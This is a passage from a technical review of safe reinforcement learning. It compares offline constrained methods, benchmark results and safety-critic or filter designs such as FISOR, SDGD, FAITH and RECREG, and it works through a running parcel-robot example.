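C is the largest cost of a single step and γ is the discount factor. The two ε terms measure how far the learned policy is from the safe one, and how far the safe one is from the best possible. With γ at 0.99, the first factor is 20,000 × C, but no policy can have a total discounted cost above about 100 × C. The bound is therefore informative only if the two square roots add up to less than 0.005, so the support for LSPC comes from its experiments.

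#### States with no safe way out

FISOR, from Zheng, Li and colleagues' *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning with Feasibility-Guided Diffusion Model* (2024), pursues a stricter goal. It aims for no violations at all, so it has to identify the safe set. Let h(s) be positive in an unsafe state and zero or negative elsewhere. Xue, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Model-Based Proactive Cost Generation for Learning Safe Policies Offline*, define the value that methods of this kind estimate:

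V(s) = min over policies of (max over time of h)

If V(s) is zero or less, at least one policy can keep the robot safe forever. For a robot rolling towards the top step too fast to brake, V(s) is already positive. An ordinary cost estimate adds up the costs of an episode, but V(s) depends only on the worst moment, so it doesn't allow a set amount of unsafe behaviour per episode.

Bai and colleagues describe FISOR as finding the largest region the dataset supports in which a safe continuation exists, then imitating logged actions with different weights inside and outside it. Inside the region, actions that preserve a safe continuation get more weight if they earn more reward, while outside it, actions that reduce the danger get more weight. A diffusion model, a type of generative network that starts from random noise and removes it in small steps, learns to produce the weighted actions.

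Both LSPC and FISOR need logs that contain safety violations, and Xue, Yuan and colleagues point out that logs from high-stakes settings may have almost none. If an operator stops a robot that is about to hit something, the last recorded state shows no collision, even though the robot's momentum would soon have caused one. A model trained on such logs may classify that state as safe.

PROCO generates the unsafe examples that the logs lack. A large language model turns a written description of the safety rule into a cautious cost function. PROCO checks that this function flags all of the known unsafe examples (up to 100) and only a modest share of the safe logs. A simulator learned from the logs then produces imagined trajectories, and PROCO adds those that break the rule to the training data for V. Adding PROCO to existing offline algorithms reportedly improved safety by more than 400% on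 simulated navigation and movement tasks. It can still miss a danger that the written rule omits or the learned simulator gets wrong.

#### Switching between ready-made policies

Constraint-adaptive policy switching (CAPS), which Chemingui, Deshwal and colleagues published in 2025, still uses a cost budget. It trains several policies with different trade-offs between reward and cost. At each step, it estimates the future reward and cost of each policy's action, then chooses the action with the highest estimated reward among those that fit the remaining budget. The parcel robot could carry one policy for the short route and another for the detour, and switch policies when its budget ran low. CAPS relies on learned cost estimates, which Liu and colleagues designed CDT to avoid.

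### Reward gradients inside a cost-limited planner

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupled Guidance Diffusion for Adaptive Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning*, state the separation most explicitly. Their method, Safe Decoupled Guidance Diffusion (SDGD), uses a diffusion model to generate a whole stretch of future states and actions. The robot carries out the first few steps and then plans again. Ideally, the planner would draw trajectories τ from this distribution:

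p(τ | l) ∝ β(τ) × 1[C(τ) ≤ l] × exp(λR(τ))

Here l is the cost limit, and β(τ) is the probability of the trajectory under the logged behaviour. The middle factor is 1 for a trajectory within the limit and 0 for any other, so a trajectory over the limit has zero probability however large its reward. The last factor favours high reward, and λ sets how strongly.

A planner cannot sample from that distribution directly, so SDGD approximates it. Each denoising step moves the noisy plan in the direction

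(1 + w) × s(τ, l) − w × s(τ, ∅) + λ × ∇R(τ)

The *score* s is the direction of change that makes the plan more like the training data. In a method called *classifier-free guidance*, the network computes s once with the cost limit as an input and once without it, and the setting w amplifies the difference. The last term is the direction in which a separate network's reward prediction rises fastest.

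Under the approximation, a large enough reward term can outweigh the strict limit. Suppose one number in the plan is the robot's clearance from the stairs. The score is +0.3 with the limit and +0.1 without it, and w is 2, so the first two terms give 3 × 0.3 − 2 × 0.1 = +0.7, which moves the plan away from the stairs. The short route delivers more parcels, so the reward gradient is −1. With λ at 0.5, the total is +0.2 and the plan still moves away. With λ at 1, the total is −0.3 and the plan moves towards the stairs.

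The team's own results show the same effect. On driving tasks with w = 1, raising λ from 0.01 to 0.08 increased reward from 0.39 to 0.51 and cost from 0.14 to 1.84 times the limit. With w = 4, the same change increased reward from 0.41 to 0.45 and cost only from 0.11 to 0.52 times the limit.

To limit the problem, Chen and colleagues change the labels used to train the reward predictor. They subtract a penalty from the return of any logged stretch that incurs a cost in its first few steps, which the robot would carry out before replanning. The penalty is large enough that every such stretch scores below every stretch without early costs. With rewards from 0 to 1 per step, 32-step plans and γ = 0.99, for example, it must exceed 27.5. They don't penalise later costs, because the planner can still avoid them.

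They show that this relabelling reduces the cost that reward guidance adds, if avoiding early costs also tends to lower the total cost and the approximation error is small. Relabelling does not guarantee that a plan will meet the limit, and it weakens the separation between safety and reward because the reward predictor now learns from costs. The fixed penalty also discourages all immediate cost, even when the operator has allowed a generous budget.

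The team also swapped the two roles, using the gradient to reduce cost and conditioning the network on reward. The swapped version exceeded the cost limit on all five tasks they tried. On one, where a car has to press buttons among hazards, its cost was 2.01 times the limit, compared with 0.63 for SDGD. They attribute this to unreliable cost predictions, which correlated only weakly with the true cost when plans were half-finished. Both versions separate cost from reward, so this test compares ways to use each in the planner and provides little evidence about whether to separate them.

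SDGD makes about two decisions a second on a workstation graphics card. That is probably too slow for a robot beside a staircase, though it is faster than the earlier diffusion planners in the team's comparison.

### Scores on a shared benchmark

Most of these methods report results on DSRL, a benchmark that Liu and many of the same collaborators released after CDT. It supplies logs for 38 tasks from SafetyGym, BulletSafetyGym and MetaDrive, the three simulators in the RCDT tests. As in those tests, DSRL scales reward so that the worst return in a task's logs is 0 and the best is 1, and divides cost by the budget.

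The usual protocol averages over three budgets: 20, 40 and 80 in SafetyGym, and 10, 20 and 40 in the other two simulators. This is fairly lenient, because a policy can pass while exceeding the tightest budget. For example, a policy with a cost of 16 per episode has cost-to-budget ratios of 1.6, 0.8 and 0.4 on the stricter set. The average is 0.93, so it passes despite exceeding the tightest budget by 60%. Chen and colleagues used a single budget of 10 for every task.

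The table below gives results from three papers that tested CDT against other methods. Each mean is taken over all of a paper's tasks. TREBI is an earlier diffusion planner that uses gradients from a cost predictor. TraC sorts whole trajectories into desirable and undesirable ones by reward and cost together, then learns to imitate the first group and avoid the second.

| Comparison | Method | Tasks within budget | Mean cost | Mean reward |
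| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Koirala and colleagues, usual budgets | CDT | 18 of 28 | 0.89 | 0.54 |
| | BC-Safe | 24 of 28 | 0.62 | 0.35 |
| | FISOR | 28 of 28 | 0.07 | 0.34 |
| | LSPC-S | 27 of 28 | 0.19 | 0.43 |
| | LSPC-O | 28 of 28 | 0.26 | 0.54 |
| Bai and colleagues, usual budgets | CDT | 23 of 34 | 0.98 | 0.53 |
| | FISOR | 28 of 34 | 1.93 | 0.40 |
| | RCDT | 29 of 34 | 0.82 | 0.63 |
| | TraC | 30 of 34 | 0.74 | 0.51 |
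| Chen and colleagues, budget of 10 | CDT | 16 of 38 | 2.61 | 0.41 |
| | TREBI | 15 of 38 | 1.94 | 0.28 |
| | CAPS | 21 of 38 | 1.66 | 0.35 |
| | FISOR | 27 of 38 | 1.90 | 0.35 |
| | SDGD | 36 of 38 | 0.70 | 0.33 |

The separated methods kept more tasks within budget than CDT in every comparison, and LSPC-O did so without losing average reward. But two coupled methods, RCDT and TraC, also beat CDT by a wide margin, so separation cannot fully explain the improvement over CDT.

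### Where the differences come from

In Chen and colleagues' results, CDT had a higher average reward than SDGD over all 38 tasks, but it earned some of that reward by exceeding the safety limit. On the 15 tasks where both methods met the limit, SDGD's average reward was 0.42 and CDT's was 0.35.

LSPC-O's reward advantage over CDT comes from driving tasks. On the 18 tasks where CDT stayed within budget, LSPC-O averaged 0.66 and CDT 0.56, but on the 11 that were not driving tasks, CDT led by 0.73 to 0.66. Over all nine driving tasks, LSPC-O scored 0.72 and CDT 0.42. In Bai and colleagues' tests on the same nine tasks and budgets, RCDT scored 0.69 with a single policy that learns from both reward and cost. LSPC-O and RCDT can stitch trajectories together because they estimate future reward, but CDT can't do this. Those estimates therefore seem to explain the driving gain better than separating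 safety from reward does.

FISOR also estimates future reward, but it scored only 0.36 on the driving tasks, most likely because it has the stricter goal of incurring no cost. In Koirala and colleagues' comparison, this goal led it to use only 7% of the permitted cost. A designer who has set a budget of 20 may not want to give up so much reward to stay so far below it. FISOR's low cost in those results reflects its stricter goal more than the benefits of separate models.

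FISOR's results depend just as much on the choice of tasks. It exceeded the budget on six of Bai and colleagues' tasks, in one case by a factor of 18, and Koirala and colleagues' comparison included none of the six. Most of its worst failures were on tasks where a robot circles a point inside a narrow safe zone. These failures suggest that a separate model of the safe set offers little protection when that model is wrong.

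A strict budget also widens the gaps between methods. CDT passed about two thirds of the tasks in the first two comparisons but 42% in the third. SDGD's lead partly reflects how well it handles strict limits. That is a real advantage, but its 36 tasks are not directly comparable with LSPC-O's 28.

Rerunning a method can also change its score. Koirala et al. and Bai et al. used the same budgets on 26 shared tasks, but CDT stayed within budget on 18 of them in one paper and 20 in the other. The gap between RCDT's 29 tasks and TraC's 30 is therefore too small to mean much.

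SDGD's architecture does not fully explain its result, since TREBI is also a diffusion planner and kept only 15 tasks within budget, slightly fewer than CDT. How the cost limit enters the planner seems to matter more than the type of network. But SDGD also benefits from relabelled rewards, and CDT also takes its cost limit as an input, so comparing the two does not isolate the effect of any one difference. SaFormer's test with and without its critic isolates the effect of a separate safety model better than these rankings do, although on an easier problem.

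### Making a reward-trained model safer afterwards

*Lyapunov-Guided Self-Alignment* (Han, Kim and Lee) reverses this order. It starts with a decision transformer that has learned only about reward and tries to make it safer at test time, without changing its weights or using any cost data. The transformer's next action depends on its recent history, so the method, SAS, supplies an invented history that may steer it towards safer behaviour, much as an example in a prompt steers a language model.

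To invent a history, the method adds a network that predicts the next state, so that the transformer can generate whole trajectories. Each state-action pair has an *energy*, which is minus the logarithm of how often the model predicts it will be visited, so unfamiliar situations have high energy. From several generated trajectories, the method takes the one with the lowest peak energy and keeps the few steps leading up to the peak. It generates more trajectories from there and selects the one that moves most consistently towards familiar situations. A few steps of that trajectory become the invented history.

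The second stage borrows from Lyapunov functions, which engineers use to prove that a system stays within limits. The proof relies on a quantity that never rises along a path, so if it starts below some level, it stays below that level. Han and colleagues derive a bound on the chance that the selected trajectory leaves the familiar region, and the bound tightens as the program simulates more trajectories.

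That bound is about familiarity, so it protects people only if familiar behaviour is safe. The most familiar route in the parcel robot's logs is corridor A, beside the stairs, so a method that favours familiar states would steer the robot along that corridor.

| Method | Navigation: cost | Navigation: reward | Running and circling: cost | Running and circling: reward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
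| Decision transformer | 1.24 | 0.37 | – | – |
| Decision transformer with a random imagined history | 1.13 | 0.39 | – | – |
| Decision transformer with SAS | 1.03 | 0.40 | – | – |
| CDT | 1.18 | 0.39 | 1.04 | 0.68 |
| CDT with SAS | 0.90 | 0.39 | 0.37 | 0.34 |

The navigation scores are averages over 12 SafetyGym tasks, and the others cover eight BulletSafetyGym tasks. SAS reduced the reward-trained model's cost by 17% and slightly increased its reward, even though SAS has no information about cost. But the average cost stayed above the budget, and the number of navigation tasks within budget rose only from four to five. A randomly chosen imagined history produced more than half of the cost reduction.

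SAS worked better on CDT, which was already trained on cost information. It brought CDT's average cost below the budget in both task groups, without reducing reward in navigation. On the running and circling tasks, however, it halved the reward, while BC-Safe, which only imitates safe trajectories, earned a reward of 0.52 at a cost of 0.82. These results favour adding SAS to a model that already has safety information, and give little support for adding safety to a reward-trained model afterwards.

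### The case for optimising safety and reward together

*EpiFlow* (Tayal, Tayal and Prakash, 2026) argues that methods such as FISOR lose reward because they learn safety and performance separately and combine them afterwards. For example, one network may correctly estimate that the parcel robot can deliver 20 parcels from its current position, while another correctly estimates that it can stay safe. But no single policy can do both, because delivering 20 parcels requires the short route, which is unsafe. The robot may head for the stairs while it can still get back safely, and then have to turn round.

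Their alternative, Epigraph-Guided Flow Matching, asks how much reward is possible without ever entering an unsafe state. For a state x and a required return z, they define

V(x, z) = max over policies of min(return − z, smallest safety margin)

The safety margin is negative in an unsafe state, so V is at least zero only if a single policy can achieve a return of at least z and stay safe throughout. The largest such z is the best safe return.

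Suppose the short route earns 20 parcels with a smallest margin of −5, and the detour earns 14 with a smallest margin of 100.

| Required return z | Short route | Detour | V |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 17 | min(3, −5) = −5 | min(−3, 100) = −3 | −3 |
| 14 | min(6, −5) = −5 | min(0, 100) = 0 | 0 |

The robot can safely earn a return of at most 14, so a return of 17 is not safely attainable. Separate estimates would give min(20 − 17, 100) = 3 for the first row, wrongly implying that it is. Tayal and colleagues prove that combining separate estimates this way never gives too low a value, and that it gives too high a value whenever the most rewarding policy and the safest one differ enough.

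As the robot earns reward, the program subtracts it from z and adjusts for discounting, much as CDT updates its return-to-go. But here the program derives the target from V, so the operator does not have to guess it. A generative network then learns actions that score well at the largest feasible z and stay close to the logged behaviour.

Learning V from a fixed dataset was difficult. The network tended to ignore z and output a plain safety estimate, because z affects the training targets only indirectly. To prevent this, the team also train separate estimates of reward and safety, and penalise V whenever it exceeds the combination of the two. The joint method therefore needs both separate models to provide an upper bound, although neither can replace it.

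With a cost budget of 10, the joint method averaged a reward of 0.56 at a cost of 0.03 on a boat-navigation task and four speed-limited robots. FISOR did worse on both measures, averaging a reward of 0.45 at a cost of 0.25. On eight running and circling tasks, Tayal and colleagues report that their method earned the highest reward of any method with no violations.

FISOR scored lower in this comparison than in Chen and colleagues' tests. On the four-legged ant, it earned 0.65 here, against 0.81 for the joint method, but Chen and colleagues recorded 0.89 for FISOR with the same budget and no cost. On the one-legged hopper, FISOR earned 0.02 here and 0.17 in their tests, while the joint method earned 0.15. The two teams started their test episodes from different states, so the figures don't establish which method is better. They suggest, however, that part of the joint method's lead comes from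 how its team ran FISOR.

The theory also assumes that an action always has the same result in a given state. If results are random, a cautious version would need to know the worst possible outcome of each action, but a log records only the outcome that occurred. The experiments did not include CDT, so they don't show how the two ways of coupling safety and reward compare.

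## Safety critics and backup policies trained beside a task policy

Offline methods learn about danger from logs. A learner that can act, in a simulator or under supervision, collects its own evidence. A separate component can turn that evidence into a warning, usually an estimate of how likely failure is after a given action. The network that produces this estimate is called a *safety critic*, and it often works with a backup policy trained only for safety.

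### Estimating the chance of failure

Let c be 1 if a step ends in failure and 0 otherwise. The critic's value for taking action a in state s satisfies a Bellman equation, which defines the value of one state through the value of the next:

Q(s, a) = E[c + (1 − c) × γ × Q(s′, π(s′))]

Here s′ is the next state, π is the policy that acts from then on, and γ is a discount factor. The factor 1 − c stops the count after a failure. If γ is 1, Q is the chance of ever failing. A smaller γ gives later failures less weight.

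Suppose the parcel robot has three states: on the open floor, at the stair edge, and fallen. The backup policy steers away from the stairs, and on the open floor it never fails. At the edge, each step takes the robot back to the open floor 50% of the time, leaves it at the edge 40% of the time and sends it down the stairs 10% of the time. With γ at 0.9, the value at the edge is

Q(edge) = 0.1 + 0.9 × (0.5 × 0 + 0.4 × Q(edge)) = 0.1 / 0.64 = 0.156

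If the task policy proposes cutting across the open floor to the edge, the critic gives that action a value of 0.9 × 0.156 = 0.141. The program compares this value with a threshold ε:

- If Q(s, a) ≤ ε, the robot carries out the task policy's action.
- If Q(s, a) > ε, the robot carries out the backup policy's action instead.

With ε at 0.2 the robot may cut across, and with ε at 0.1 it may not.

Discounting makes the critic underestimate risk. Without it, the chance of a fall after cutting across is 0.1/0.6, or about 0.167, so a threshold of 0.15 on the discounted estimate would permit an action riskier than the designer intended.

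The choice of π matters more. The figures above give the risk if the backup policy takes over after the first step to save the robot. If the robot instead carries on with its deliveries, π is the task policy, which keeps driving along the edge and falls on one step in ten. The value at the edge then rises to 0.1/0.19, or 0.526, and the value of cutting across rises to 0.474.

The critic learns from experience. The program stores each step, and training moves Q(s, a) towards the right-hand side of the equation for the stored steps. Some of those steps must be failures, because if c is 0 on every stored step, the critic learns that every action is safe. The failures have to come from a simulator, a protected training area or old records.

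### The first designs

In 2020, Srinivasan and colleagues proposed training a safety critic first, on a task where failures are acceptable, and then using it to rule out risky actions while a policy learns a new task. The same year, Thananjeyan and colleagues introduced Recovery RL, which learns its critic from offline data and adds a second "recovery policy" that takes control when the critic's value passes a hand-picked threshold. In *Towards Safe Reinforcement Learning with a Safety Editor Policy* (2022), Yu, Xu and Zhang object that the offline data and the hard switch between policies make this design inflexible.

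Their alternative, SEditor, needs no pretraining and never switches. One policy proposes an action â to earn reward, and the safety editor takes the state and â as input and outputs a correction Δ. If actions range from −1 to 1, the robot carries out â + 2Δ, limited to that range. The factor of 2 lets the editor override any proposal. For example, a correction of −1 turns full speed ahead (1) into full reverse (−1). Most proposals are harmless, so most corrections should be close to zero, which is an easy pattern to learn. A version whose editor output the final action directly earned clearly less reward on the navigation tasks.

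The editor maximises

λ × S(s, a) − max(0, R(s, â) − R(s, a))

S is the estimated future safety of the final action, R is the estimated future reward, and λ is a Lagrange multiplier. The second term is the reward lost through the correction. SEditor therefore doesn't fully separate safety from reward, since its editor also learns from reward estimates. When Yu and colleagues replaced the reward term with the distance between the two actions, the return fell sharply on two car-racing tasks, and on a track with obstacles the car hardly improved. A small change in steering can greatly reduce the reward, which the distance doesn't measure. On 12 navigation tasks, the two versions did about equally well.

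The tests allowed one violation per 2,000 steps, a limit 50 times stricter than the usual one for the navigation tasks. The team scored each method by its reward relative to an unconstrained learner's. If a method exceeded the limit, they multiplied its score by the permitted violation rate divided by the actual one. Across the 14 tasks, SEditor averaged 1.10, against 0.67 for a single policy with a Lagrange multiplier and a network of twice the usual size. PPO with a multiplier averaged 0.04. SEditor's average exceeds 1 because it earned more reward than the unconstrained learner on some tasks.

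Yu and colleagues give two reasons why two policies might do better than one. Avoiding a collision usually requires looking only a few steps ahead, so the editor may have an easier problem than the task policy and learn it sooner. The editor also redirects a bad proposal instead of only penalizing it, so the robot keeps exploring. On one example map, the single policy stayed in a small area early in training, while SEditor found its way between the obstacles. But SEditor still has to violate safety constraints to learn them, and its violation rate sometimes oscillated around the limit.

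### FAITH: a filter that limits the worst harm

Zhang, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *FAITH*, keep reward out of the safety components altogether. The designer supplies a harm function h(s), which is positive in unsafe states and larger in worse ones. For a humanoid robot near a person, h measures how far any part of its body reaches into the person's space. The critic estimates the worst harm that will follow if the robot takes action a and then does its best to stay safe:

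Q(s, a) = max(h(s), min over a′ of Q(s′, a′))

As with FISOR's worst-moment value, zero or less means that a safe future exists.

| Component | What it learns from | What it learns to do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Safety critic | Stored steps and their harm | Predict the worst future harm |
| Backup policy | The critic | Pick the action with the least predicted harm |
| Filter | The critic and a range of proposed actions | Correct unsafe proposals as little as possible |
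| Task policy | Reward earned with the filter on | Propose actions that earn reward after filtering |

The backup policy supplies the minimum in the critic's equation and acts in some training episodes. It has no role after training, when the robot runs only the task policy and the filter. The filter's loss for a proposal â and a final action a is

‖a − â‖² + λ × max(0, Q(s, a) + δ)

where δ is a safety margin and λ grows during training. If no action is safe, the second term is positive everywhere, and a large λ pushes the filter towards the least harmful action. An ideal filter's predicted harm would exceed the minimum by at most D²/λ, where D is the largest distance between two actions. For a single control from −1 to 1, D is 2, so a λ of 100 keeps the excess below 0.04. Unlike the Safety Transformer's probabilities, this critic's values can all be high at once.

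In the simplest test, a mass slides along a line and must stay within 1 unit of the centre, but the reward is highest 2 units away. FAITH stayed safe in every episode that began in a state from which it was possible to stay safe, and its return of −220.6 was close to the −219.4 of a mathematically optimal controller. On Car-Circle, a driving task from Safety Gym, FAITH was the only method in the main comparison without a violation.

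Zhang and colleagues then simulated a 29-joint humanoid robot, first walking near a forbidden region and then recovering from a push. They compared FAITH with a hand-designed filter that treats the robot as a single moving body and adjusts its walking speed.

| Controller | Walking: safe episodes | Walking: return | Pushed: safe episodes | Pushed: return |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No filter | 80.37% | 2,428 | 21.53% | 123 |
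| Hand-designed filter, strictest setting | 99.95% | 2,094 | 84.52% | 116 |
| Hand-designed filter, looser setting | 99.71% | 2,362 | 78.56% | 117 |
| FAITH | 99.95% | 2,365 | 85.45% | 80 |

In the walking test, FAITH matched the return of the looser hand-designed filter with about 2 unsafe episodes in 4,096 instead of 12, a real but modest gain. In the push test, its lead of 0.9 points over the strictest hand-designed filter could be chance, and it earned much less reward because the robot fell away from the person instead of trying to stay upright. The test does not count a fall as unsafe. The robot learned to protect its head and hands because of penalties in the reward, so even here some safety information reached the task policy. The team also ran the controller on a real robot but collected no statistics.

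Removing parts of FAITH shows how much depends on the training data and on λ.

| Version | Sliding mass: safe | Sliding mass: return | Car-Circle: safe | Car-Circle: return |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Full method | 100% | −220.6 | 100% | 19.2 |
| No backup-policy episodes in the safety data | 83.9% | −221.6 | 97.7% | 18.2 |
| A quarter of the maximum λ | 0.01% | −208.2 | 95.3% | 19.0 |
| Task policy trained without the filter's effects | 97.5% | −230.5 | 98.4% | 9.0 |
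| New task policy trained with the finished filter | 99.98% | −221.1 | 100% | 18.5 |

FAITH's task policy needs no penalty weight, but its filter has one, λ. On the sliding mass, reducing λ to a quarter of the maximum made almost every episode unsafe. Doubling it instead kept every episode safe and reduced reward only slightly.

### RECREG: an allowance of risk for every step

In *RECREG*, Goodall and Belardinelli (2026) also use the rule that hands control to a backup policy, but choose the threshold to limit the risk over a whole episode. The operator sets a maximum chance of failure, ε, and the program gives each step an allowance, with the allowances adding up to no more than ε. The task policy's action goes ahead only if the chance of failure, with the backup policy in charge afterwards, is below that step's allowance. They prove that this keeps the total chance of failure within ε whatever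 the task policy proposes, provided that the risk estimates are accurate and the backup policy is safe enough at the start.

An even split is very strict. If ε is 0.05 and an episode has 100 steps, each step gets a risk allowance of 0.0005. Goodall and Belardinelli suggest keeping a running budget and subtracting only the risk of failing on the current step, which leaves more of the budget for later steps.

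RECREG also handles rules that depend on past events, as long as a small state machine can track them. In the submarine game Seaquest, one rule requires the player to surface within 30 steps of picking up a diver. The screen does not show how long ago the player picked up the diver, so the tabular version of RECREG adds a counter to the state.

The backup policy is trained to minimise the probability of ever failing, with early and late failures counting equally. If the environment's transition probabilities are known, the program can calculate the risks exactly. Otherwise, it estimates those probabilities from past steps or trains a critic to predict failure within a fixed number of steps. Training the backup policy and this critic without discounting avoids the underestimate of risk seen in the three-state example.

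Goodall and Belardinelli's main objection to Recovery RL is its choice of π. Recovery RL's critic predicts failures for the combination of task policy and recovery policy, so in the three-state example it would estimate the risk of cutting across at between 0.141 and 0.474. A filter using that critic blocks some actions from which the backup policy could have rescued the robot.

On four small tasks with known probabilities, RECREG earned more reward than ProbShield, an earlier method with a formal guarantee. It exceeded the required safety level on three of them, and on the fourth its measured safety was 95.1% against a target of 96%, which is within the reported error. When RECREG had to learn the risks, it still reached the target on almost all the small tasks, and most of the misses came in the larger ones. A version with neural networks scored higher on Seaquest than two other safe learning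 methods while keeping violations low. For one of the two Seaquest rules, the low violations are little evidence that the method works. An unconstrained player rarely broke that rule either, because surfacing with a diver on board and avoiding enemies is good play.

### Guardian: a rule from outside

*GUARDIAN* (Cai, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) separates safety enforcement from the task policy but does not learn the safety part. The designer supplies a rule that labels each action in each state as allowed or forbidden, and the program replaces a forbidden action with the nearest allowed one. The task policy learns from a mixture of recorded and new experience. *GUARDIAN* is therefore useful evidence about how a task policy learns when its actions are filtered, but not about learned safety models.

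The team tested Guardian on 26 Atari video games, with 100,000 steps of play in each. On a scale where random play scores 0 and a human scores 1, Guardian averaged 3.02, compared with 2.07 for RLPD, the method it builds on, and 2.69 for the best competitor. In a safety test on Seaquest, the median time to the first violation was 9,634 steps, compared with 4,156 for a classifier-based filter. These violations suggest that the guarantee did not fully carry over to that test. In most of the 26 games, a player who makes a mistake loses a life and therefore points, so safety and reward seldom conflict.

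### Credit for replaced actions

Suppose the robot proposes the short route, which would deliver 20 parcels, but the filter sends it on the detour, which delivers 14. The learning algorithm has to credit the 14 parcels to either the short route or the detour, and published methods differ on which.

| Rule | Learned value of the short route | Learned value of the detour | What the task policy then proposes |
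| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Credit the proposed action | 14 | 14 | Either route |
| Credit the executed action | Whatever it was before | 14 | The short route, if its old value is above 14 |
| Credit the executed action and give the rejected one zero | 0 | 14 | The detour |

When the safety filter replaces an action, Recovery RL and FAITH train the task policy on the action it proposed rather than the one executed. This treats the filter as part of the environment, and the proof that a perfect filter need not reduce reward relies on this view. Training on the proposed action also suits PPO, which compares an action's probability under the new and old policies and so needs an action that the policy itself produced.

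The drawback is that the robot has no reason to stop proposing the short route. If the filter wrongly lets it through one time in ten, the proposal is worth 0.9 × 14 + 0.1 × 20 = 14.6, so the task policy will make it every time. This can magnify the filter's errors, an objection Goodall and Belardinelli raise to Recovery RL. A designer also can't switch the filter off after training, because the policy has never had to choose the detour itself.

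Guardian stores the executed action. Algorithms that learn from old experience can do this easily, since they can learn from an action regardless of who chose it. But no experience ever corrects the value of the short route. Standard updates value a state by the actions available in it, so if the short route started with a guess of 20, every state leading to the junction may appear to be worth 20 too. Cai and colleagues prevent this by using only allowed actions to calculate the next state's value.

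Blocking bad actions did little for the score unless the value estimates also took the blocking into account. When the team removed that correction in six games but left the filter on, the score in every game fell by at least 70% of the drop from removing the whole Guardian. In Qbert, the full method scored 17,464, the version without Guardian 13,867 and the version with uncorrected values 13,478.

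RECREG credits the executed action and sets the value of the rejected one to zero, so the task policy learns to stop proposing the rejected action. Goodall and Belardinelli prove that the values converge to the best ones available under the filter's restrictions. The proof requires non-negative rewards. If the robot instead lost a point for every minute on the road, all the permitted routes would have negative values and the rejected one, at zero, would look best. Learning may also suffer early in training, because a poor backup policy makes the filter reject actions that a better one could handle, and a value of zero gives the task policy little reason to try them again later.

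Two designs avoid the choice. SEditor estimates the value of the final action and passes the learning signal back through the editor, so the task policy learns how the editor will change each proposal. The Safety Transformer removes forbidden actions before the learner picks one, so the proposed and executed actions are always the same.

No experiment has compared these rules with the same filter. RECREG did better than Recovery RL, but it also uses a different critic. FAITH shows that the task policy's training has to include the filter's effects in some form, because leaving them out cut the return on Car-Circle from 19.2 to 9.0. Crediting the proposed action seems reasonable when the filter is accurate and will stay on. If the designer wants to remove the filter eventually, the task policy needs some signal against the actions the filter rejects.

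### Reusing safety knowledge

Ray and colleagues conjecture that learned costs transfer between tasks better than learned rewards, which would be another reason to keep the components separate. If the parcel robot later has to clean floors, it can keep the component that has learned about the stairs. If a single policy has learned reward and cost together, there is no clean way to keep what it learned about cost and discard what it learned about reward.

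How much carries over to another task depends on what the critic estimates. The value of 0.141 for cutting across is for the case where the backup policy takes over, so it depends on the building, the robot and the definition of a fall, but not on the parcels. The value of 0.474 depends on the delivery policy driving along the edge, so it would be wrong for a cleaning policy that turns back there.

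Srinivasan and colleagues tested pretrained critics on simulated navigation, a four-legged walking robot and a robot hand that turns an object. On new versions of each task, the critics reduced falls and drops during learning. FAITH's finished filter also worked with a newly trained task policy, with almost no loss of safety or return. The new policy was for the same task, so the result shows only that the filter did not depend on one particular policy.

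*Reinforcement Learning by Guided Safe Exploration* (Yang, Simão and colleagues, 2023) transfers a whole policy instead of a critic. This policy, a *safe guide* called SaGui, trains in a controlled environment that supplies costs but no task. A reward for the distance it moves at each step encourages it to explore. A new policy, the student, then learns the real task while the guide protects it.

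The student's reward at each step includes an extra term:

task reward + β × log(probability that the guide would take the same action)

The weight β is the Lagrange multiplier. When β is 2, an action the guide would take half the time loses about 1.4 points, and an action it would take 1% of the time loses about 9.2. When the student is safe, β is small and the student can follow the task reward. The guide can also take control. In the more successful version, the student acts until it incurs its first cost in an episode, and then the guide finishes the episode. This works for a cost budget but would not work if no violations were allowed, because the guide takes over only after the first one.

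The tests used three Safety Gym environments with hazards, and the guide never saw the goals that the student had to reach. Only SaGui and EGPO stayed safe throughout training in all three. EGPO's expert could already do the target task, yet its student was still unsafe without the expert, while SaGui's student could eventually act alone.

To compare reusing a frozen guide with ordinary pretraining, Yang and colleagues trained two standard safe learners with a movement reward in place of the real one, then continued training them on the real task. This pretraining didn't keep the learners safe and sometimes made matters worse. The researchers suspect that a policy adapts badly when its reward changes. A frozen guide avoids this problem because the new reward never alters it.

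They also give conditions under which every policy that is safe in training, including the guide's, is safe in the real task. The real task must have the same actions as the training task and at least as large a cost budget. The guide's state representation must also preserve everything that affects cost, so that any policy has the same expected cost in both tasks.

The last condition is the most likely to fail. If the office polishes its floor, the robot needs more room to brake, and a critic trained on the old floor will underestimate the danger at the stairs. The old records contain no cost for a new glass door. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that a change in the costs, or in the situations the robot meets, can make the old safety knowledge useless. Even in an unchanged building, cleaning may take the robot into corners that deliveries never reached, where the critic has no data. FAITH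 became less safe without its backup-policy episodes, which shows how much such gaps can matter.

The savings are also partly hypothetical, because the comparison leaves out the guide's own training, which is unsafe. The team excluded it on the grounds that many later tasks can reuse the guide, but in the experiments, students used the guides only to reach goals.

### Two controllers that learn at different speeds

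When a filter and a task policy learn together, each keeps changing the problem the other has to solve. FAITH freezes the filter during each update of the task policy. *Safety-Focused Reinforcement Learning Using Risk-Sensitive Coupled Control* (Lin, Moothedath and Borkar, 2026) updates both continuously, but takes much smaller steps for the task estimates than for the safety estimates. The ratio of task to safety step size shrinks towards zero, so the task learner can treat the safety estimates as almost stationary.

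The method is called coupled because two controllers act at every step and the outcome depends on both. However, each has its own table of values, so in this report's terms the policies and value estimates are decoupled, though both controllers learn from the same experience. The emergency controller picks the action that best keeps the system in the safe set, assuming the regular controller takes the worst possible action. Its protection doesn't rely on a sensible task policy, which should also make the emergency controller easier to reuse.

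The regular controller minimises its average task cost in an altered version of the environment. The probability p of moving from state i to state j becomes

p × e(j) / (Λ × e(i))

where Λ is the long-run chance of surviving each further step and e measures how good a state is for survival. Suppose the parcel robot moves from the open floor to the edge half the time. From the edge it returns half the time, stays a quarter of the time and falls a quarter of the time. Then Λ is 0.89 and e is 1 on the open floor and 0.78 at the edge. The altered chance of moving to the edge is 0.5 × 0.78/0.89, or 0.44, and the altered chance of falling from the edge is zero.

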